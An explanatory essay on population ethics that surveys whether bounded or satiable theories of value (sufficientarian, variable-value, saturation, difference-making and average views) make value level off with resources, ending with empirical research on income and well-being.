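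The simplest sufficientarian measure of value adds up how far each person falls below the threshold and counts the total as a loss. The loss can never be less than zero, so nothing improves once everyone has enough. This makes the value satiable, but it also makes an empty universe as good as a thriving one, since neither contains any shortfalls. Someone who finds that unacceptable could also count benefits above the threshold, without giving anyone priority. If those benefits include creating happy people, the theory combines a satiable demand that comes first with a linear one that comes second, and a civilisation that had met the first could still use more resources to create value.

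John Rawls applied a similar idea to whole societies in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His just savings principle requires each generation to save enough for later ones to establish and maintain just institutions. Once those institutions are secure, the required net saving falls to zero, and a generation does its duty by preserving what it inherited. Rawls thought great wealth was unnecessary for a just society and could become a distraction.

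Utilitarian calculations can instead require very high rates of saving. Mogensen presents an economic model with generations of equal size, a return on capital of r and an extinction risk of δ per period. If equal proportional increases in consumption are equally valuable, the best share of output to save is approximately (r − δ)/r. With a 4% return and a 0.1% risk, this is 97.5%. A more realistic model by the economist James Mirrlees still implied saving up to half of net income. Mogensen's model doesn't involve creating extra people, so the high saving rate is due entirely to the many generations who benefit. Rawls avoids this demand by asking what justice requires instead of what would maximise welfare. His principle limits what one generation owes another, though he could accept that further wealth would do some good.

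Michael Slote (1984) proposed satisficing consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. In one of his examples, a hotel manager finds a poor family stranded outside and gives them a free cabin. He picks the first suitable cabin on his list without looking for the best one, and Slote thinks he has done nothing wrong.

Ben Bradley objected in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) that such theories permit people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose that saving 100 people counts as good enough, and that 150 will be saved if an agent does nothing. The satisficing rule permits her to block the rescue of 50 of them even if this benefits nobody, because saving 100 is still good enough. The objection is powerful because blocking the rescue saves her no trouble, whereas the manager's behaviour seemed acceptable partly because it saved him some. The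 resources an agent needs depend on how the standard is set. One star might be enough to meet a fixed standard, but reaching 90% of the best achievable outcome takes 90% of the stars if value is linear in resources.

### Further lives that add less

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, argues that adding people is worth more when the population is small than when it is large, even apart from how the new people affect everyone else. If humanity had dwindled to a thousand people, another thousand might seem far more important than they would in a world of billions. Variable-value views rest on this idea.

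Their main appeal is that they avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, for any population of very happy people there is some much larger population, with lives barely worth living, that would be better. Ng (1989), in *What should we do about future generations*, describes a theory that avoids it by maximising "number-dampened" total utility. A simple formula of this kind is

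V = w · N · (1 − e^(−n/N)),

where w is average lifetime welfare, n is the number of people, and N is the population at which extra numbers start to matter much less. With N set at 10 billion, the results in billions of units of welfare are as follows.

| Population | Total view | Variable-value view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people at welfare 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 10 billion people at welfare 10 | 100 | 63 |
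| 100 billion people at welfare 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 trillion people at welfare 1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 100 billion people at welfare 10 and 100 billion at welfare 5 | 1,500 | 75 |

No number of people at welfare 1 can be worth more than 10, so even 1.1 billion people at welfare 10 are better. But the last row shows a serious problem. Adding 100 billion people with good lives to the population in the third row, without harming anyone, reduces its value from 100 to 75 because it lowers the average. James Hudson argued in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* that such problems make Hurka's compromise no better than the total and average views it was supposed to improve on.

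Sider (1991) replied in *Might theory X be a theory of diminishing marginal value* that some compromises escape the objection. One ranks happy people from best off to worst off, counts the first person's welfare in full, and multiplies each later person's by a steadily shrinking weight. Adding a happy person then always increases the total. But so does taking welfare from someone low in the ranking and giving it to someone at the top. With weights of 1 and ½, two people at welfare 10 and 5 total 12.5, but at 11 and 4 they total 13. Ng did not adopt his own formula as an impartial standard either. He thought the total view was correct for comparing possible futures, though people could reasonably be partial where their own interests were at stake.

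A variable-value view limits only the value of adding people. If each person's welfare is a logarithmic function of consumption, as in the model used for the total view, every doubling of resources can still add as much as 6.9 billion units in this example by making people better off. Value then grows logarithmically with resources, and it has a ceiling only if individual welfare has one.

Average utilitarianism has the same feature. Mogensen considers a history of a trillion people at welfare 10, in which 1,000 of the first 100 billion fall ill and will have welfare 0 unless cured. A chance of about one in nine million of making everyone born later 1% better off raises the expected average by as much as the cure. These calculations also assume that no one else ever exists. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that average and variable-value views behave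 like additive ones when the background population is large enough.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discussed limits on the value of quantity. One version says that in any period, extra happy lives can add only a limited amount of value, but extra suffering can be bad without limit. He rejected it because it leads to what he called the Absurd Conclusion. In his example, there are an enormous number of extra people, nearly all with excellent lives, but one in ten billion suffers so much that their life is not worth living. If they live ten billion at a time over many centuries, the good in each century outweighs the suffering, and the outcome is very good. If they all live in the same century on different planets, the value of the happy lives reaches its limit while the suffering keeps adding up, so the outcome is very bad, even though only the dates have changed. Applying the limit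 to all of history would remove the dependence on dates, but a large enough population with the same tiny proportion of suffering would still be worse than no population at all.

### Variety that runs out

The last restriction concerns repetition. The forum post *Population ethics and the value of variety* compares ten identical people with ten different people, all equally happy, and suggests that many people would value the second group more. A hundred identical copies of our universe also seem hardly better than one, while a hundred equally good universes that differed in interesting ways would be much more appealing.

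Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory that William MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, formalizes this intuition. It starts with two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is a copy of the best-off person in Variety. Most theories of population ethics imply that Homogeneity is better. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of the best-off person would benefit some and harm nobody, so it would be an improvement. The resulting world has the same number of people at each welfare level as Homogeneity, so theories that rank worlds only by welfare levels must rank the two equally. Anyone who prefers Variety has to reject one of these steps.

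Forethought offers several reasons to prefer it. Most people who could live for an extremely long time would choose many different wonderful experiences over endlessly repeating the best one, even if they would never get bored. If variety is good within a life, it may be good across lives too. The first person to reach the South Pole achieved something that the thousandth did not, and Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than another replica of it. A sceptic could reply that variety is useful only because it helps people learn, or because we are unsure what is valuable and should not stake everything on one kind of life. Forethought accepts that these considerations explain part of the intuition but doubts they explain all of it.

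The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In *The Saturation View*, a later reply to comments on the draft, MacAskill says that any theory on which art or nature has value of its own has the same implication. He also compares the world to a single life, in which a person might sensibly give up a slightly better moment for a richer whole. The comparison will persuade only those who already think the boundaries between people matter little morally. MacAskill acknowledges that some readers simply consider Homogeneity the best possible future.

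The draft's toy model gives a type of experience the value x/(x + 1), where x is the amount of welfare realised in experiences of that type or similar ones. One unit provides half of the maximum value, and three units provide three quarters. If there are m completely separate types and an agent divides R units equally among them, the total value is mR/(R + m). Nine units are therefore worth 0.9 out of 1 with one type and 4.5 out of 9 with nine types. With nine types, the agent needs 81 units to reach 90% of the maximum. More variety raises both the maximum and the resources needed to approach it.

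The ceiling could be extremely high. In its draft, Forethought suggests that approaching it would take at least trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and considers a version in which each type is only half saturated after trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. Multiplying these gives a scale of 10^60. If the units are whole lives, the 10^58 digital lives that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn estimate would be only 1% of that scale, and value would still rise almost linearly with the number of lives. If the units are experiences that last a few seconds, each century-long life contains about a billion of them, and the same 10^58 lives would contain ten million times as many experiences as the scale. Forethought favours experiences as the unit, but its figures are only illustrative, so they do not establish whether the theory is satiable in practice.

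On this theory, the first copies of a life are worth almost as much as the original. MacAskill contrasts this with the claim that two identical experiences are one experience, so an exact copy adds nothing. That claim is stricter about exact copies but places almost no limit on value, because changing the shade of an object in the background would make an experience count in full again. A civilisation could therefore fill the universe with nearly identical lives and gain value from each one.

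### Combining limited goods with bads

A theory that limits the value of good things also needs a rule for bad ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways of combining goods and bads. An agent can apply the bounded curve to each separately and then subtract, or subtract bads from goods first and apply the curve to the result.

Suppose the saturation scale is one star in each case, and a civilisation uses all 10^22 reachable stars for good except one, which is full of suffering. With separate curves, the goods are worth 1 and the bads subtract 0.63, leaving 0.37. A flawless society around a single star would be better than this vast civilisation, because it would be worth 0.63. On this view, resources beyond a few stars add almost nothing good but create more opportunities for something to go wrong.

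Subtracting first gives the vast civilisation a value of almost exactly 1. But under this method, small differences can matter far too much. If a million galaxies of flourishing exactly cancel a million galaxies of misery, then adding one common-sense utopia turns a future no better than extinction into one with most of the attainable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this very hard to accept, and they regard separate curves with no meaningful limit on bads as perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view.

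But without a limit on bads, Forethought points out, a guarantee of a billion galaxies of suffering could be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss combined with a minuscule chance of a far larger number of lives that are slightly worse than nothing. Keeping the limit leads to a problem that the draft calls "cheap suffering". Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. She can choose a policy that would add one barely happy life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the badness of suffering has a limit and the universe in the second case is close enough to it, she should choose the policy. Forethought regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest objection to its theory.

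### Values that a local share cannot satisfy

Some values require few resources but still cannot be fulfilled within a small region. Someone whose prohibition on torture concerns only her own conduct can comply anywhere without using any resources. But if she wants nobody to be tortured, a peaceful planet of her own is not enough while torture continues elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of pro-life ethics, on which the more than 70 million abortions performed each year are a moral catastrophe. Someone with this view would not be satisfied with receiving a star system where nobody had an abortion. The same applies to people who think that owning a digital mind is wrong even if the mind enjoys its life.

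Satisfying such values takes a small part of every region, while satisfying a person-affecting or sufficientarian value may take all of one small region. If enforcing a prohibition uses 0.1% of each star's output, everyone keeps 99.9% of their resources, yet across 10^22 stars the total equals the output of 10^19. Other people may easily accept the prohibition if they don't want to do what it forbids. If they do want to, their main loss is freedom, and extra resources may not compensate for it.

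Environmental values also divide this way. Someone who wants to protect Earth's ecosystems could be fully satisfied in common-sense utopia, where people have restored the planet to a natural paradise. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe environmentalist and suffering-focused views on which the only good outcome might be to leave most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. Someone with this aim needs no energy or matter for their own use but counts every settled star system as a loss. They therefore compete directly with total utilitarians, who would see the preserve as a waste of nearly everything valuable.

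Strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering and seeks to minimise it. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it as the limiting case of theories that cap the value of goods at ever lower levels while leaving bads unlimited. The best possible value is zero, and a lifeless universe achieves it without using any resources. But if suffering exists or might arise elsewhere, a negative utilitarian has reason to acquire as many resources as would help prevent it. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that the theory would oblige a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly to do so. Some related theories rest on claims about what benefits people. Christoph Fehige, whom Knutsson lists among philosophers with positions roughly like his own, argued that creating a desire and satisfying it is no better than never creating it. On this view too, extra resources cannot improve an empty world, but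 they can reduce the frustration of desires wherever it occurs.

The table shows how each theory treats goods and bads, and whether an agent with a small region of space could obtain nearly everything the theory values.

| Theory | Shape for goods | Shape for bads | Can a local share satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting, welfare levels off with lifespan | Levels off | Limited to existing people | Yes, unless distant aliens or copies count |
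| Person-affecting, welfare proportional to lifespan | Linear | Grows with existing people's suffering | No |
| Sufficientarian, only shortfalls count | No gain above the threshold | Linear in shortfalls | Yes, if nobody elsewhere falls short |
| Rawls's just savings | Duty ends once just institutions are secure | Not a sum of bads | Yes, for each society |
| Satisficing consequentialism | Same as the underlying value | Same as the underlying value | Yes for a fixed standard, but not for a high share of the best outcome |
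| Variable-value | Numbers level off, average welfare may not | Depends on the version | Yes, if individual welfare also levels off |
| Parfit's limit on quantity | Bounded in each period | Linear | Yes for goods, no for bads |
| Saturation View | Bounded, perhaps at a vast scale | Linear or bounded, depending on the version | Only if the scale is small enough |
| Universal rights and prohibitions | None required | Grows with violations anywhere | No |
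| Leaving space untouched | Grows with the area left alone | Grows with settlement | No |
| Negative utilitarianism | None | Linear | Only if there is no suffering elsewhere |

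## Why a bounded theory may act like a linear one

If value has a ceiling, the worth of a second star depends on how much good already exists. Many people adopt a ceiling to avoid fanaticism, and the most natural version applies it to the universe as a whole. But if the universe already contains an enormous amount of good, everything a civilisation from Earth could add covers only a short stretch far along the value curve, and a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that someone who accepts such a theory should in practice treat value as linear in resources, and so would be about as hard to satisfy as a total utilitarian.

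The argument depends on a large background population, meaning the lives that an agent's choice does not affect. Tarsney and Thomas define it as the smallest number of lives at each level of welfare that would exist under any of the agent's options. This definition ignores identities, so if a choice changes which mice are born next year but not how many of them have good or bad lives, next year's mice still belong to the background.

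Earth's past alone contains a great many lives. About 10^11 humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals were alive at any time and that one in ten died each year, which gives 6.6 × 10^17 mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Counting all vertebrates over the past 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10^20. To allow for the view that a mouse should count for less than a person, each mammal can be weighted by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons. The weighted total for mammals is still about 10^13, a thousand times the present human population.

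Other civilisations could add far more than Earth's past. The universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach, so if life arises in many places, at least about 99% of it lies beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas are confident in their lower bound for Earth's past but consider anything about aliens speculative.

### Average utilitarianism with a large background

Suppose there are Z background lives with an average welfare of c. Adding n lives with an average welfare of w raises the average for everyone by

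n(w − c)/(Z + n).

If Z is far larger than n, the denominator hardly changes from one option to the next, so an average utilitarian will rank the options by n(w − c), where c is the average welfare of the background. A critical-level view whose critical level is c ranks them the same way. Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism and variable-value theories converge on critical-level views as the background grows. They also show that many egalitarian theories converge on versions of prioritarianism.

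In one of their examples, ten billion people have a welfare of 1. An agent can either raise everyone's welfare to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. With no background population, an average utilitarian always prefers to help the existing people, because no number of new people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2. Adding background lives with a welfare of 0 can reverse this preference. If the agent can create ten billion new people, the two options are equally good with 30 billion background lives, and creating the new people is better with any more than that. With 10^20 background lives, creating about 6.7 billion people is as good as helping the existing ones.

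The fraction n/(Z + n) reaches half its maximum when n equals Z, so average utilitarianism is satiable when the future population can grow far larger than the background. Bostrom estimated that an interstellar civilisation could support 10^52 digital lives of a century each. All the vertebrates in Earth's past are a very small background by comparison, so an average utilitarian would get nearly all the attainable value from a tiny fraction of those digital lives. Value keeps growing in proportion to the future population only if the background is larger than that population, which requires many other civilisations.

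Tarsney and Thomas calculate how this affects the importance of preventing extinction. They assume ten billion people today with a welfare of 1, and a future population of 10^17 with a welfare of 2 if humanity avoids a catastrophe that has a 50% chance of happening. The background has an average welfare of 0. We can use their results to work out how much welfare each person today should give up to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

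| Background lives | Average utilitarianism | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 | 0.02 |
| 10^13 | 0.000004 | 0.02 |
| 10^20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the middle row, preventing extinction matters two thousand times as much as in the first, but doubling the future population would make almost no difference. The last row is the only one in which the average utilitarian cares about the size of the future in the way a linear theory requires.

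Even then, nobody knows which linear theory the average utilitarian should follow. If the background consists mostly of small animals that die young, its average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it is negative, adding lives slightly worse than nothing could count as an improvement. If the background consists mostly of advanced civilisations, the average might be very high. Adding many happy humans would then lower it, and the harm would grow in proportion to their number.

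At least one theory does not become additive. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. Suppose the background contains a huge number of people with a welfare of 100. On this theory, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 comes after the whole background and so has almost no weight. Tarsney and Thomas treat results like this as a reason to doubt the theory.

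### When a large background straightens the curve

The phrase "a short enough stretch" leaves open what the stretch has to be short compared with. The answer comes from a derivation in ordinary calculus rather than from Moorhouse and MacAskill or Tarsney and Thomas. Suppose value is a smooth function f of the total amount of good and rises ever more slowly as good is added. Let B be the good in the background and x the amount that humanity adds. For small x,

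f(B + x) − f(B) ≈ f′(B)·x + ½f″(B)·x².

The first term is linear and the second measures the bend. The bend is negligible only if x is small compared with the bending scale, −f′(B)/f″(B). Economists call the reciprocal of this scale absolute risk aversion. The bend can therefore be significant even when x is a tiny fraction of the background, depending on how the bending scale changes as the background grows.

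| Curve | Bending scale | Effect of a vast background |
|---|---|---|
| x/(x + s) | (B + s)/2 | Value becomes nearly linear |
| ln(1 + x/s) | B + s | Value becomes nearly linear |
| 1 − e^(−x/s) | s | The curve keeps its shape |
| tanh(x/s) | Falls towards s/2 | The curve stays bent |

Suppose that s is one star and that the background contains a hundred times as much good as humanity could produce with all 10^22 reachable stars. With the curve x/(x + s), using all the stars is worth 1.99 times as much as using half of them, so value is linear for practical purposes. With the exponential curve, the value humanity adds is

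f(B + x) − f(B) = e^(−B/s) · (1 − e^(−x/s)).

The background multiplies the value of whatever humanity adds by the same extremely small number. The first star still provides 63% of the value that humanity can add, and five stars still provide 99%. Multiplying all values by a positive constant cannot change any choice, so the theory remains satiable however many aliens there are, and an agent with this curve refuses the same gambles as it would in an empty universe.

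The large-background argument therefore works for only some bounded theories. Forethought makes the argument for bounded theories in general, but it fails for tanh, the function Forethought uses as an example. A large number of background lives also doesn't guarantee a large B. For a theory that applies a curve to total welfare, B is the background's total welfare, and 5 × 10^20 animals whose lives are neutral on average add nothing to it.

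Uncertainty about the background weakens the argument even for curves that do straighten. Tarsney and Thomas show that two theories will rank gambles the same way if a large enough background is certain to exist. Consider an agent with the curve x/(x + s) who thinks there is a 1% chance that the universe is otherwise empty. Humanity can add almost 1 unit of value if it is empty, but only about 10^-26 units if the background contains 10^24 stars' worth of good. Nearly all the expected value therefore comes from the 1% chance that the universe is otherwise empty, and the agent can get 99% of it with 99 stars.

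The effect is weaker for average utilitarians because the value they can add shrinks in proportion to the size of the background rather than to its square. If an average utilitarian thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity is alone, and otherwise expects a background a hundred times larger than humanity's future, about 92% of the stakes depend on humanity being alone. They should then act mostly as if a tiny part of the possible future population were enough.

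### Limiting the difference humanity makes

A theory can also make value level off by putting the ceiling on the difference humanity makes, whatever the rest of the universe contains. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this view, we care about what we do inside our own bubble, however many others there are. The ceiling must still be low enough for humanity to get near it using the stars within reach. Otherwise, value would again be almost linear in resources.

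A difference-making view also avoids an objection to a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, which is that the welfare of ancient societies or alien civilisations could affect what is best to do today. Forethought considers this absurd. Tarsney and Thomas describe how others could exploit such a dependence. Suppose everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives and send us proof. The average welfare of the background population would then be close to zero, and we would start to act like total utilitarians, as the Andromedans wanted. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty objection, because almost any agent can be exploited in some way.

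The complaint does not apply to every theory that caps the value of the universe. With the exponential curve, an agent can ignore the ancient Egyptians and the Andromedans as long as their welfare is independent of the uncertainties in the agent's own choice. A difference-making view must ignore them even when their welfare is not independent in this way, which causes problems.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a fair coin and three options. The total goodness of the world is as follows, with one of the paper's numbers filled in.

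| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 22 |

Options A and B each give a 50% chance of a world with a goodness of 10. Otherwise, A leads to 20 and B leads to 22. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning it is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some levels. Anyone who simply wants the world to be better should choose B.

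But compared with doing nothing, A always makes a difference of 10, while B makes a difference of 0 on heads and 22 on tails. An agent who is averse to risk in the difference they make may choose A. If their utility is the square root of the difference, they prefer A as long as B's difference on tails is below 40. (The paper mentions only values up to 22.5, but its figures imply 40.) If their utility instead follows the bounded curve with a saturation scale of 10, A is worth 0.63 and B can never be worth more than 0.5, so they would choose A even if B made a difference of a trillion on tails.

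Such agents can also defeat their own purposes as a group. Greaves and colleagues imagine two philanthropists, Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one will succeed. Each wants to be sure of making a difference, so both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives but do some harm, which they could have avoided by both choosing the risky project and still saved four lives.

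Civilisations that cap the value they place on the difference they make could do the same on a larger scale. Suppose a billion of them each choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over an independent 1% chance of a future with a million times as much welfare. The universe ends up with a billion utopias. If they had all gambled, it would almost certainly have contained about ten trillion utopias' worth of welfare.

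Greaves and colleagues conclude only that these preferences are not purely benevolent. They leave open whether something else, such as the desire for a meaningful life, could justify them. An agent who maximises the expected difference they make would avoid both problems, but value would then be linear in that difference, with no upper bound. The forum post *Better difference-making views* adds that aversion to risk in one's own impact gives special status to a default option. This aversion may lead to doing nothing, since almost any action could backfire.

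A related proposal applies a theory only to an agent's causal future, meaning what the agent can still affect. This excludes ancient people and most aliens, but Tarsney and Thomas show that it can make average utilitarians work against each other. Suppose one agent must create either a person with a welfare of 0 who lives only today or a person with a welfare of −1 who lives only tomorrow. Tomorrow, a second agent will create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the life at 0 is already over, the second agent ignores it and creates one person at 6. The first agent wants three people at 5, so they create the life at −1. The second agent must count that life, and three people at 5 then give the higher average. Both agents would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three people at 5.

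The restriction may not even remove the background. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10^12 wild mammals and 10^14 wild vertebrates will live over the next century, and most human choices will hardly change how many of them live at each level of welfare.

### Goods and bads under a ceiling

If we put a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes, we still have to decide whether to apply the curve to goods and bads separately or to their net total. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two futures, one with 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad, and the other with 5 units of good and nothing bad.

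With joint aggregation, the first future counts as 9 units of good and is always better than the second. With separate aggregation, it is better only if raising the goods from 5 to 10 adds more value than the one unit of bad takes away. Moorhouse and MacAskill think joint aggregation would make a theory implausibly insensitive to bads, so they expect the two methods to disagree. With the bounded curve, however, whether they disagree depends on the saturation scale.

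| Future | s = 1 unit | s = 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods and 1 bad, aggregated jointly | 0.9999 | 0.59 |
| 10 goods and 1 bad, aggregated separately | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 5 goods and no bads | 0.99 | 0.39 |

When s is 1, five units already provide almost all the value that goods can contribute, so five more cannot make up for even one unit of bad. When s is 10, the value of the goods is still far from its ceiling, and both methods rank the larger future higher. The methods disagree when s is below about 4.2 and agree when it is above. The choice between them therefore matters most for values that are easily satisfied.

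A single star system of bads, one part in 10^22, can spoil a future that fills the reachable universe because extra goods beyond the first few stars do nothing to offset the bads. If goods and bads both have a saturation scale of one star, a civilisation with vast amounts of good can reach 90% of the maximum value only if bads fill no more than about a tenth of a star. At a hundred billion people per star, this allows about ten billion miserable people among 10^33. A civilisation confined to one star could have the same number of miserable people, who would make up a tenth of its population, although its goods would be further from the ceiling.

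Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a theory with separate aggregation, unlike one with joint aggregation, makes a near-best future hard to reach, even though a few stars would supply all the good possible under that theory.

### Why badness may have no floor

These calculations assume that bads have a limit too. Forethought argues against a limit on bads by describing a common-sense infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support an enormous number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can either let this future happen or build a new technology. The technology will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts or make the population ten times as large.

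If ten times as many suffering beings are ten times as bad, the decision-maker should build the technology only if the chance of the larger infernotopia is below 10%. (Forethought's text gives 10% as the chance of the painless ending, apparently by mistake.) If badness instead follows the bounded curve and s is one solar system, the original infernotopia is already 63% as bad as anything could be, so the decision-maker should accept up to a 63% chance of making it ten times as large. Forethought finds it fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion to the number of victims, and concludes that there is no limit to how bad things can be.

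Moorhouse and MacAskill reach the same view by considering a world already close to such a limit, where either form of aggregation would allow a choice that seems clearly wrong. With separate aggregation, an agent could add any amount of further suffering in exchange for a small amount of good. With joint aggregation, the agent could accept a coin flip that adds either an arbitrarily large amount of suffering or enough good to compensate for the suffering already there.

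These intuitions are strong, but they lead to an awkward theory. Someone who puts a ceiling on goods to avoid fanaticism will still be fanatical about bads, because a tiny chance of enough suffering can outweigh any certain benefit. The problem is extreme for the exponential curve. If we extend the curve below zero, an infernotopia ten times as large as the saturation scale is about 13,000 times as bad as one equal to that scale. An agent who uses this curve can therefore ignore the background only by being extraordinarily averse to large losses.

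The asymmetry between goods and bads can also make human extinction look desirable. Suppose common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit of value, and an infernotopia around one star is about as bad as this utopia is good. A civilisation that filled all 10^22 star systems with suffering would then be 10^22 times as bad as the best possible future is good. If the chance of this outcome is greater than 1 in 10^22, the expected value of humanity's survival is negative, and Forethought observes that promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do. Joint aggregation doesn't help, because it limits the value of good futures in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that the bounded theories on which a near-best future is easiest to reach are also unusually likely to favour extinction.

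A defender might reply that a surviving civilisation could prevent suffering elsewhere. That could change the sign of the expected value, but the change would depend on facts about aliens, not on the ceiling. Disputing the probability is less promising, because nobody has good enough evidence to put the chance of a cosmic infernotopia below 1 in 10^22.

Raising the limit on goods helps only if the increase is very large. If the limit equaled the value of a galaxy of flourishing star systems, the threshold would be about 1 in 20 billion. For survival to be worthwhile despite a 1% chance of the worst outcome, the limit would have to be worth at least 10^20 flourishing star systems. Approaching that limit would take about a hundredth of the cosmic endowment, so common-sense utopia would once again provide almost none of the attainable value.

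## How fast welfare stops rising with income

Several of the theories described so far, including person-affecting and average utilitarianism, are satiable only if each person's welfare levels off as they get more resources. Nobody knows how much welfare a person would gain from owning a star, but psychologists and economists have measured how welfare varies with income among people alive today.

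Their results bear on two claims. One is that an extra dollar adds less welfare for a rich person than for a poor one (diminishing returns). The other is that beyond some income, extra money adds no welfare (satiation). If welfare rose with the logarithm of income, returns would diminish but welfare would never satiate.

Readers can mistake the first claim for the second if they look at a graph carelessly. When the horizontal axis is marked in equal dollar steps, a logarithmic curve flattens so much on the right that it seems to reach a plateau. The same curve is a straight line on an axis where each step doubles income.

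### The $75,000 plateau

The best-known claim of satiation comes from Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents in 2008 and 2009. The survey measured life evaluation by asking people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best possible). It measured emotional well-being with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt happy, worried or sad.

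Kahneman and Deaton found that life evaluation rose steadily with income. People with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 rated their lives 0.227 points higher than people in the band below, and people above $120,000 rated theirs another 0.226 points higher. But between the top two bands, reports of positive feelings rose by only 0.35 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that emotional well-being stops improving at about $75,000 a year.

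Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no plateau. He used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed US adults at random moments how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Across 1.7 million answers, reported well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with a slope of 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that.

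Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions had created the earlier plateau. In the surveys that found the plateau, more than 80% of the answers from people with higher incomes were already at the highest possible level of positive feeling, so these people had almost no room to report feeling better. In his own study, only 5.5% of the answers were at the top of the scale. His participants were not a representative sample, though their incomes closely matched the US distribution and their life satisfaction rose with income much as it does in representative surveys.

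In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They found a plateau only among the least happy people at each income. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to a statistically insignificant 0.34 above it. At the 30th percentile it hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21, and at the 85th it became steeper. They suggest that money relieves many kinds of misery up to about $100,000, but cannot relieve what remains, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

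The reanalysis resolves most of the disagreement, since the Gallup questions could detect unhappiness but could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. It also confirms that income makes only a small difference to how people feel. The median person with a household income of $250,000 was about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person with $15,000, or about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. At that rate, a person 30 points from the top of the scale would need more than ten million times their income to reach it.

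*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* describes analyses of the American Time Use Survey and a German panel survey that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

### Life evaluation around the world

*Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) looked for satiation in people's judgements of their lives. In Gallup data from 155 countries, average life evaluation rose with the logarithm of GDP per head, and the slope was steeper among countries above $15,000 per head (0.67) than among those below (0.25). Households on either side of $15,000 could be compared within 98 countries, and the slope was steeper for the richer households in 61 of them.

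They also examined a US poll of 1,014 people that recorded unusually high incomes. The share who called themselves very happy rose from 35% at household incomes under $10,000 to 60% at $75,000 to $100,000 and 83% at $250,000 to $500,000. But the last group had only 15 people.

A steeper line among rich countries would mean that welfare levels off even more slowly than a logarithm. But richer countries may also have other advantages, such as less corrupt governments, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of money. Analyses also disagree about the shape. *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction* groups countries by GDP per head and finds that life satisfaction flattens above $15,000 and may peak between $26,000 and $30,000.

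*Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (Jebb, Tay and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study to report satiation among individuals. It fitted flexible curves to Gallup data from about 1.7 million people and located the income at which each curve stopped rising. Worldwide, life evaluation levelled off at $95,000 and emotional well-being at $60,000 to $75,000. These figures are household income divided by the square root of household size, so $95,000 for someone living alone corresponds to $190,000 for a household of four.

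Only 12,800 respondents, about 1% of those in the main analysis of life evaluation, had incomes above the worldwide satiation point. Their average score was 7.40, compared with a predicted 7.58 at the satiation point. This decline is hard to explain if money simply runs out of uses, since that would produce only a plateau. Ray reports in *Being Too Rich Can Hurt Your Chances at Happiness* that the researchers suggested heavier workloads and greater demands on time might be responsible, in which case people give up other things they value to earn high incomes.

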